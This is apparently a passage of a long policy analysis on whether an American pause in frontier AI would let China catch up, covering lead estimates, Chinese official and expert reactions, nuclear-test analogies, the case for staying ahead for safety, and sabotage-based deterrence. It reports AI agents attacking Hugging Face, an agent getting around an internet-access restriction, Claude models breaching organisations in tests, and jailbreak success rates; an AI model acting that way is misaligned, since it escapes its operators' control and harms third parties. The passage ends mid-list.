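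Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would wait for evidence of severe danger before slowing the riskiest research. They want the government to define in advance when automated AI research becomes too risky and, once that threshold is reached, to encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Their plan would preserve the lead until the threshold was reached, but it depends on recognising in time that this has happened.

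The table shows how fast China would have to move, on average, to erase the American lead during a full stop.

| Length of full stop | Chinese pace that erases a 7-month lead | Chinese pace that erases a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 117% of today's | 150% of today's |
| 1 year | 58% | 75% |
| 2 years | 29% | 38% |
| 3 years | 19% | 25% |

A six-month pause would probably leave the United States ahead, unless AI sharply accelerated Chinese research or someone stole the best American models. Amodei's proposed holds of 60 to 90 days would set research back by at most three months, even if they stopped it entirely.

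Whether an American lead would survive a one-year pause depends on how fast China can advance without an American model to follow. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply that China would take about 12 months to close a gap of 4 to 8 months, which means advancing at one-third to two-thirds of today's pace. At 58% of today's pace, which is within that range, China would erase a 7-month lead in a year, so the best available estimates don't show who would be ahead.

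Over two or three years, the outcome is much clearer. China would overtake the United States even if its compute stopped growing, because better software alone would keep its progress at about 54% of today's pace. Only a large slowdown in China, by choice or by agreement, could prevent that. Chips would also become a less reliable safeguard over time. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China could approach or reach American levels of AI chip production within a decade if it keeps importing about 90 advanced lithography machines a year, even though they are of an older type than ASML's best.

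A long stop also makes it more likely that China automates AI research first. Suppose American companies would otherwise have done so in mid-2028, 18 months from now. If they stopped today, and China needed 7 to 13.5 months to reach their present level and then the same 18 months to automate AI research, it would finish in 25 to 31.5 months, while a three-year stop was still in force. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, near-superintelligent AI eventually makes progress 25 times as fast. One month at that speed is worth about two years at today's, so the United States might be unable to catch up when it resumed.

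The AI Futures Project concludes that the United States can gain at most about a year of extra time by slowing down on its own, while international agreements could add years and possibly decades.

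## How competitors would respond to a Western pause

These estimates take China's pace as given, but Beijing and Chinese companies would decide how to respond to an American pause. They could stop too, carry on as before, speed up to take the lead, or agree to stop and secretly break the agreement.

### What each response would require

| Response | Money | Chips | Belief about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
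| Match the pause | Developers give up some future sales | Training chips become free for other work | The race is too dangerous, and the Americans have really stopped |
| Carry on | No change | No change | None in particular |
| Speed up | Investors or the state pay for a sprint | Much more compute for frontier models within months | The danger is tolerable and the lead is worth having |
| Agree and cheat | The state pays for a project without customers | A large stock that inspectors don't know about | As for speeding up, and inspectors will miss it |

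By default, Chinese companies would train the models they had already planned, because continuing requires no new decision, though they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

China would need more chips to speed up, and it is short of them. To close a 7-month gap during a six-month American pause, it would need one extra month of progress, which by the earlier formula requires about 24% more compute. Closing a 9-month gap would take three extra months of progress and about 90% more compute. If the leading Chinese laboratory has 40 of the country's 100 units of compute, it would need about 10 more units to close the smaller gap and 36 more to close the larger one, which is 60% of what everyone else in China has. Beijing could get some of this compute by admitting the Nvidia chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Sudden approval of those imports during an American pause would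 be an early sign that China was trying to catch up.

China might lose less than expected by matching a pause. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. The analyst Wei Sun blames American chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A company that stopped training frontier models could serve customers with its training chips instead, which would suit the Chinese government because it cares most about putting AI to use.

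The greater drawback for China is that if both countries stopped on the same day, it would be agreeing to stay about seven months behind and would have to trust the Americans not to restart first. It might prefer to catch up before stopping. A government that races mainly because it fears falling behind could find this the most natural way to match a pause, but until it stopped, Washington might wrongly conclude that it was trying to win.

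If China cheated on a pause agreement, it could not openly use the frontier models it built, because releasing a model better than the agreement allowed would expose the violation. The state would therefore have to fund the project and keep its researchers quiet. A single company might also cheat without telling Beijing, to get ahead of its competitors at home.

### What the Chinese government said

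On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, a Reuters reporter asked China's foreign ministry about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk to slow down. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026) records a three-sentence reply. Guo called AI a consequential technology for all humanity, urged all parties to develop it openly and inclusively, and warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper its governance. He did not say whether China would slow down or whether anyone else should.

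Several journalists reported Guo's remarks as a refusal to slow down. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, told Russian readers that Beijing saw no reason for a pause, but the transcript contains no such statement. The headline of Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes to Beijing a phrase that seems to come from a newspaper. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, traces "Cold War playbook" to an editorial that the state-run Global Times published the day before Guo spoke. The ministry would have to reverse itself to negotiate a slowdown it had already rejected, but an editorial leaves it free to negotiate one.

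China's minister of state security published a magazine article the same weekend. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which relays The Washington Post, presents it as a response to the slowdown proposal. But the quoted passage is about countries that restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security, and the minister had probably finished the article before Amodei's essay came out.

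The Chinese government has also issued warnings. On the day Guo spoke, an official standards body published an updated AI safety framework that described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement. The framework said the possibility of AI developing beyond human control "demands attention and vigilance", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. President Xi had called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate. Both statements are evidence that Beijing recognises the danger, but neither commits it to slowing down.

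### What Chinese newspapers and experts said

State media attacked the Americans' motives more than the idea of slowing down. A China Daily editorial called the proposal "self-serving" and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It objected to a global safety framework without China, but recommended cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

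The Global Times interviewed several experts two days later. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports these remarks and presents the whole American debate as an argument about how best to contain China.

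Ma's prediction is the easiest of these to test. An American company could prove him wrong by visibly slowing down and letting people he trusts check its work. Even that would not settle Li's suspicion, since a company that had overspent might welcome an excuse to stop.

Senior Chinese scientists responded more directly at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that no single worry should hold up progress. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. But he also called for mandatory incident reporting. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls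 From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays these comments from the South China Morning Post.

Gao's exception could be broad. Full recursive self-improvement might well take a system beyond the limits its designers set, so he could oppose a pause and still accept a rule against such self-improvement. Knowing when the rule applies would be difficult. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance which model will cross the line.

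Some Chinese researchers favour more caution. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, under the title "Better slow than sorry". In July, People's Daily interviewed Xue about the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it, according to Pekingnology. The party evidently allows its own newspaper to discuss these dangers, but that does not mean it has adopted a policy of caution.

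Chinese developers have said less about slowing down. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on US-China cooperation, Xiao (2026) notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have recently publicly discussed artificial general intelligence, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She sees their statements as a sign of growing agreement with American laboratories. The statements also show that both men expect to build artificial general intelligence, so they are weak evidence that either would stop.

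Chinese experts close to the security services have been open to talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from AI Safety in China, covered reactions to the May summit, including an essay from CICIR, a think tank linked to the ministry of state security. But these experts were discussing a dialogue, and Amodei did not propose a slowdown until four months later.

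The September reactions are also weak evidence of how China would respond to an actual slowdown. Amodei had combined his proposal with demands for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and Chinese critics were responding to all three. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States keeps restricting China's access to compute. Nobody has yet offered Beijing a pause that would lift or ease those restrictions.

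Washington has not offered a pause. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September dialogue, but neither government's list of results mentions pacing. Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. Chinese officials could fairly ask why they should match a pause that the American government opposes.

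### What happened when American companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which allows a small test of how competitors react.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, on models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it stopped training its most capable models, and stopped most other work in which those models used tools, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. It promised to resume only once it had better safeguards.

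No major competitor announced that it would stop in response. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's plans. Google said the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of programming agents. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

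Those releases show that Google did not hold back finished products while a major competitor was in difficulty. But Google had probably done much of the work on the models before OpenAI's September halt, so the releases don't show whether it changed its research plans. It is also unclear whether Google had promised any restraint. The Insider lists it among three companies that agreed in September to work together on moderating the pace, while the China Daily editorial and the question put to Guo name Musk's company instead.

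Anthropic's delay of pretraining is an even weaker test, because competitors did not know about it until Anthropic announced it on 30 November, 12 days after Google's last release. A better test will come in the first months of 2027, when competitors will have had time to react to the delay, the 14-day hold and Anthropic's pause in general releases of new frontier models.

Anthropic used some of the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not think six weeks would be ruinous. Altman says OpenAI's own slowdown did hurt its competitive position.

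Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for the delay. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and an evaluator with enough access could check whether a training run had started. But a Chinese government that distrusts American institutions would not have to believe METR's findings.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, reacted much as Chinese newspapers had. He said that rules only the largest companies can afford would let them keep newcomers out. A competitor in either China or the United States has no reason to join a slowdown that it sees as an attempt to keep it behind.

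These cases provide little evidence about a long pause, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed only for weeks. OpenAI also slowed after its own systems had misbehaved, which gave competitors a reason to check their systems but not necessarily to stop. The cases do suggest that one company's short slowdown does not by itself make everyone else stop. Fudan University relays the same reasoning from a report on how a pause might work, which proposes that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, provided that compliance can be effectively verified.

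### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once paused nuclear testing at the same time without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would suspend testing and called on the other two to do the same. The United States and Britain completed their own tests first, and the Soviet Union resumed testing. After a last Soviet explosion on 3 November 1958, none of the three tested another nuclear weapon for almost 34 months.

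The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on any inspections to verify their pause in nuclear testing, and their promises were loose. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, an American ally that had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, which gave Khrushchev an excuse to resume.

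In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note warning that this would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others, according to Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990). The tests began on 1 September, and the Soviet Union set off more than 50 nuclear explosions in about two months. The largest was about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times the Hiroshima bomb, and remains the largest nuclear explosion in history.

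A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union was almost certainly getting ready while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground within two weeks, but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. It had let some of its preparations lapse, and President Kennedy was reluctant to test there again.

The United States lost some of its technical lead because of the moratorium. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains, and he vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspection. But the loss was limited. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate in 1963 that American nuclear forces as a whole were clearly superior, although the Soviet Union was ahead in the very largest weapons, which the United States had chosen not to pursue.

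One reason is that the moratorium covered nuclear tests but not warhead production. By declassified American figures, the US stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. Historians estimate that the Soviet Union had about 2,500. A pause in AI training that let companies keep building data centres would similarly protect the American position.

Even the ban on tests had an exception for safety. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly ran about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear reactions to check that warheads would not explode by accident, as Thorn and Westervelt disclosed in *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987). A rival who discovered the experiments at the time would have had difficulty telling whether they were meant to make the weapons safer or better. Rivals could have the same difficulty with work done under Anthropic's exemption for safety.

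The nuclear test moratorium that ended in 1961 is a poor guide to an AI pause for three reasons. First, seismographs and air samples revealed large nuclear tests within hours or days, so Washington soon knew that the moratorium was over, whereas a company can train a model without giving any such signal. Second, thousands of finished warheads protected the United States while it prepared to test again, but existing AI models may not protect a country from much better ones. Third, governments owned the weapons and paid the laboratories, whereas private AI companies would have to survive a long pause without the better products that their investors expect.

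The Soviet Union matched the American pause in nuclear testing for nearly three years, then used the progress it had stored up. China could do the same without breaking any rule, by collecting chips, data and untested ideas during a pause and using them when the pause ended. The United States would be less exposed than it was in 1961 if it kept its own teams and plans ready.

### If the United States had held back on the hydrogen bomb

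*The Advisors* (1976), by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examines an earlier choice, whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the government against a crash programme to build one. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to build one either. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. President Truman went ahead with the bomb anyway in January 1950.

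| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1952 | The United States tests its first hydrogen device, at about 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | The United States tests an ordinary fission bomb, at about 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that uses some fusion, at about 0.4 megatons |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb, at about 1.6 megatons |

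If Truman had taken the committee's advice, the most probable outcome, in York's view, is that the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build its hydrogen bomb, because it would have had no American test to spur it on or learn from. China might slow down for the same reason if American companies stopped releasing new models.

In the worst case York considers plausible, American restraint does not slow the Soviet Union, and the United States starts its own programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. The real American programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first test. At that speed, the United States would have had its own device in about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union. York thought the delay would not have endangered the country, because it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and a half-megaton fission bomb could already destroy most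 of a large city.

Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later cast doubt on York's more hopeful version. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as foolishness, and would have pressed on to exploit it either way. This is strong evidence against the hope that the Soviet Union would have matched that restraint. But York already assumed in his worst case that it would not, so his main conclusion still holds.

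York's argument depends on having a good enough substitute. The hydrogen bomb added little to what American fission bombs could already deter, so being second for six months was tolerable. If AI's main military use were somewhat better planning or cyber defence, last year's models might also be a good enough substitute. They would not be if the leading country could break into its rival's computers at will.

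Unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system could also help design its successor. A country that automated AI research six months before its rival might therefore keep extending its lead, whereas in York's worst case the Soviet Union is six months ahead in 1955 and has no particular reason to be five years ahead in 1956. Other countries could detect the Soviet test, but Beijing could pass the American frontier with a model it never released, so the United States might not know when to restart. One difference favours restraint today, because American companies could probably resume within months, not years, if they had kept their chips and staff.

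### Which response is likeliest?

China would most likely carry on as before during an American pause of up to six months that it had not agreed to. Its companies already have models in training, its officials would suspect a trick, and a large sprint would require diverting chips from serving customers. China would have the resources for a sprint to close a 7-month gap, but Beijing would have to recognise the opportunity and act within weeks, because waiting to see whether the pause was real would use up most of the six months.

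A unilateral pause of one to three years is more dangerous, because China would have time to notice that it was catching up. China's belief that it can catch up, which Chris McGuire described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, would grow stronger each month. Beijing could then more easily justify pooling compute, and investors would be more willing to back companies that might soon lead the world.

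China would probably continue developing AI at first and speed up as it caught up with the West. It might then stop if Chinese models had caused a serious accident, or if its leaders had come to believe warnings from China's own standards body about losing control of AI. But an American government should not count on China stopping. The Chinese scientists who object most strongly to a slowdown cite development as their reason, and those who favour caution have not yet changed policy.

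An agreed pause of a few months would be much easier for China to keep. It could use its chips to serve customers in the meantime, and a secret project would gain little in 90 days that it could not gain afterwards. China's most likely response to an agreement is therefore to pause too, but an agreement would be hard to reach. China would probably want relief from chip controls in exchange, and the two governments do not appear to have held the follow-up talks on AI they planned for November.

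Over several years, each side would have more to gain from breaking an agreement and more reason to suspect the other of doing so. A hidden project would still be expensive, and it would risk the disaster that led both countries to agree. It is more likely that China would keep the agreement while preparing to leave it, as the Soviet Union did before resuming nuclear tests in 1961, and then move faster than the United States. China would be less tempted to do this if inspectors could see more of its preparations and American companies could restart quickly.

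## The argument for staying ahead for the sake of safety

Nobody can count on China to match an American pause, so many people who fear advanced AI want the United States to stay ahead so that it has time to be careful. They argue that a country barely in front cannot test its systems thoroughly, while one with a year's lead can stop and fix what is wrong. The argument has five premises.

1. Whoever leads shapes how people build the most dangerous AI systems.
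2. An American or allied leader would be more careful, or more accountable, than a Chinese one.
3. A lead provides time that researchers can use to make AI safer.
4. The leader will actually spend its lead on safety.
5. Pursuing the lead does not create more danger than it removes.

Anthropic makes this case to policymakers in its paper *2028*. It warns that companies in a close race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States is far ahead. The warning about close races agrees with the race models described earlier, in which a larger lead lets the leader take more care.

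Amodei has a version of this argument for companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In it, a leading company shows that careful methods are practical, and its competitors adopt them to attract staff and customers. He says this is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

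### Safety or domination

People often make this argument alongside a different one, that the West must win to dominate, or at least to avoid being dominated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to everyone else, though he hopes the whole world will eventually join. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". President Trump holds a blunter version of the same view, seeing AI as a contest with a single winner.

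The two arguments recommend different uses of a lead. Someone who wants a lead for safety expects to use some of it for caution, and should be content to finish three months ahead instead of nine. Every month of caution is a loss for someone who wants to dominate, because they need the largest lead possible.

Anthropic's paper contains some of each. It says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. But in its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, so American companies are not using it up to make AI safer. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise criticised the Biden administration for doing too little to "maintain and extend" the lead.

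### What the leader controls

Claude Mythos is the best example of a leader shaping a dangerous technology. Anthropic built it first, and so decided who could use it. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into the same software.

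This control lasts only until followers catch up. Anthropic can put safeguards on Claude, but not on a Chinese model that reaches the same level seven months later. If the Chinese company publishes the weights, anyone can remove any safeguards the company included. The leader therefore decides how the first dangerous system of each kind is built and gets some months to prepare for the next, but it has much less influence over how the follower behaves.

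Amodei acknowledges that a company in the lead can do more to pull others towards better practices, but also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company can still do some good from second place. If that includes spreading good practices, the company has less reason to speed up the field by leading. thezvi concludes that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers far too low.

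### Are American companies more careful?

Anthropic's evidence about Chinese laboratories mostly concerns misuse. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When CAISI used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 2026 found a similar weakness.

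These are large differences, but a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still escape its developer's control, and the known failures of control in 2026 are mostly American. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Amodei wrote in his September essay that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

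The same essay, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". This is hard to reconcile with the incidents. The incidents do not show that Chinese companies are safer, because American companies have more capable models and disclose more of what goes wrong, and a Chinese laboratory might have had similar accidents without disclosing them. The evidence supports the claim that American companies are more open about their failures and better at refusing malicious users, but it does not yet show that they are better at keeping control of their models.

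### Would an American leader be more accountable?

The argument about authoritarian use applies however careful Chinese engineers are, because a perfectly aligned AI system would tighten the authorities' control by doing exactly what they asked. A dictatorship's reach is limited by how many police, censors and informers it can employ and whether they obey. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit, and points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control the population.

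Amodei fears the same mechanism could operate in the United States, because soldiers may refuse an unlawful order to fire on citizens but an automated drone army might obey it. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for mass analysis. He doubts it is safe to leave AI entirely to governments or to companies.

American institutions have not always opened their use of frontier AI to inspection. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, described reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. It also said that the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Secrecy is normal in intelligence work, but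 voters then have a harder time judging whether their government uses AI responsibly.

Private power raises a similar concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting him decide the pace, because his company is winning and was about to sell shares to the public. Brivael Le Pogam, in remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei says nothing about restraining the officials who would enforce his rules. But Amodei does propose some limits. He would let the government block models only over four specific dangers, and he wants protections against political favouritism.

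The United States still has independent courts, a free press and elections that change who governs, as the midterms did in November. China has no comparable institution that can overrule the Communist Party. An American leader would therefore be more accountable today. But this advantage could shrink as the lead grows because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, whoever could overwhelm China might overwhelm Americans too. The case for American leadership is therefore stronger for a lead of months than for one that nobody can challenge.

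### How much safety does time buy?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagrees about how much that would help. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says he thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even if AI systems speed up the research. The American lead is much shorter than that.

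Both men could be right that a year helps. If the risk of disaster is 20%, a year of work that cuts it to 10% is extremely valuable, although 10% would still be unacceptable for an airline or a power station. Lifland mainly objects to the idea that a lead alone could make superintelligence safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but thezvi complains that he never explains why he believes this.

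Extra months also do little unless people use them to look for faults and can act on what they find. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to add more than 100, including people who led work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If such transfers last, they could matter more than a short delay in which everyone keeps doing the same job.

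### Will the leader spend its lead?

Anthropic has made one clear sacrifice and loosened one promise. The sacrifice was holding back Mythos from February to June 2026, which by Amodei's account probably lost the company a significant part of its lead over its competitors.

The hold gave defenders time to repair their software, so Anthropic did use part of its lead for safety. It protected against hackers but not against loss of control, because Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout. The hold shows that a leader will give up revenue to prevent misuse, but it is weaker evidence that a leader will give up research progress to keep control of its systems.

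In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing increasingly dangerous models, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It loosened that promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February, the same day that staff gained access to Mythos. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

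Amodei says that if a company sets fixed safety requirements in advance, it can end up spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason for Anthropic to revise its list of safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the duty to pause should depend on who else is close behind. The better defence of that condition is the argument for staying ahead, since a company that stops while a less careful one carries on may achieve nothing.

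An American company's closest competitor may be another American company. In his second pacing essay, Amodei writes that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic could therefore be nine months ahead of every Chinese company and still lack a significant lead over OpenAI or Google. If each American company waits for a significant lead over all its competitors before pausing, none of them pauses, and the country never uses its lead over China to slow down. A law that slowed them all equally would remove this excuse.

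Quartz drew a similar lesson from Amodei's January essay, that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

The voluntary steps Anthropic has announced would shorten the lead very little. Lifland's group estimated how much several measures would delay two milestones, with wide uncertainty around each figure.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
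|---|---|---|
| 14-day hold on using new models for capabilities research, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day hold, required from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The same group estimates from its model that postponing Anthropic's next pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. thezvi reports that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. So far, no American company has chosen to give up months of research progress for safety. The compulsory hold that Amodei proposes would be the first measure to use up a substantial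 part of the lead.

### Why a rival might attack the leader

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. As Katzke and Futerman pointed out, a rival that expects to face one has a reason to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

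Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage should deter states from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their view, a state that makes the attempt threatens everyone else whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so its rivals will try to stop the project before it is finished. The rivals can begin with spying and secret interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expects this should see that a bid for dominance would fail, and decide against it.

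If they are right, a modest lead may be safe, but a dash for decisive advantage is self-defeating. Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work so reliably. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) raises one difficulty, which is knowing when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor alone. A government might start a war over an ordinary product if it attacked early, or act too late if it waited for proof.

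It is also uncertain how much sabotage would achieve, because a company with copies of its model weights in several data centres might resume within weeks. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, and neither can prevent the other from doing so. MAIM instead requires a state to attack another in peacetime, without being attacked first, and the target may have nuclear weapons.

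Supporters can reply that even a fair chance that rivals will wreck a project may be enough to deter a government from starting it, and that states already hack one another without going to war. This argument is reasonable for spying and minor sabotage, but less convincing for bombing, because a nuclear-armed government might not believe its rival would risk it.

Anthropic and Bauschard disagree about whether a large American lead would deter aggression. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, an overwhelming advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Bauschard warns that it might instead convince Beijing that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics suggested that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI.

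They could both be right, at different times. An advantage may provoke an attack when it is about to arrive but deter one once it exists, so the most dangerous period would be just before the leader succeeds. China has responded to the present lead by copying models, building its own chips and restricting exports of metals, which suggests that Beijing can tolerate a lead of seven to nine months. But it might react differently if American companies approached full recursive self-improvement while their president talked of winning everything. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that such adversarial rhetoric leads to good outcomes.

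### Can anyone win outright?

Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that supporters of a race tend to treat as one. They are that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing is its best option even after rivals react.

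He mainly doubts that the United States could get far enough ahead in time. It was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it failed to impose the political outcome it wanted. Its advantage over China is much smaller. Supporters of a race expect recursive self-improvement to widen that advantage enormously, but nobody knows what limits the process has or how quickly it would produce usable weapons.

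His examples are weaker evidence than he suggests, because in Afghanistan the United States was trying to remake a society, whereas a decisive advantage might require only the ability to disable China's nuclear forces. But he is right that supporters rarely say what the United States would do after winning. Threatening China would risk the war the United States hoped to avoid, and doing nothing would give China time to recover.

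His most useful point is that an AI system can be too dangerous to build and still not give a country a decisive advantage over its rival. A system might crash hospitals and power grids around the world and still be unable to disarm a nuclear state. The two countries could then race, accept the danger of losing control of AI, and end up in a stand-off like the Cold War. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety can accept all of this, because a lead can serve that purpose without outright victory, as long as the leader convinces its rival that it isn't seeking one.

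### Spending six months of a nine-month lead

Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies could build a dangerously powerful system now and China could build one nine months later. The companies could build theirs immediately, or do six months of safety work first and still expect to finish three months ahead.

- If the companies hurry, their system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Six months of safety work reduces this to 12%.
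- If a Chinese system comes first, the chance of catastrophe is 40%.
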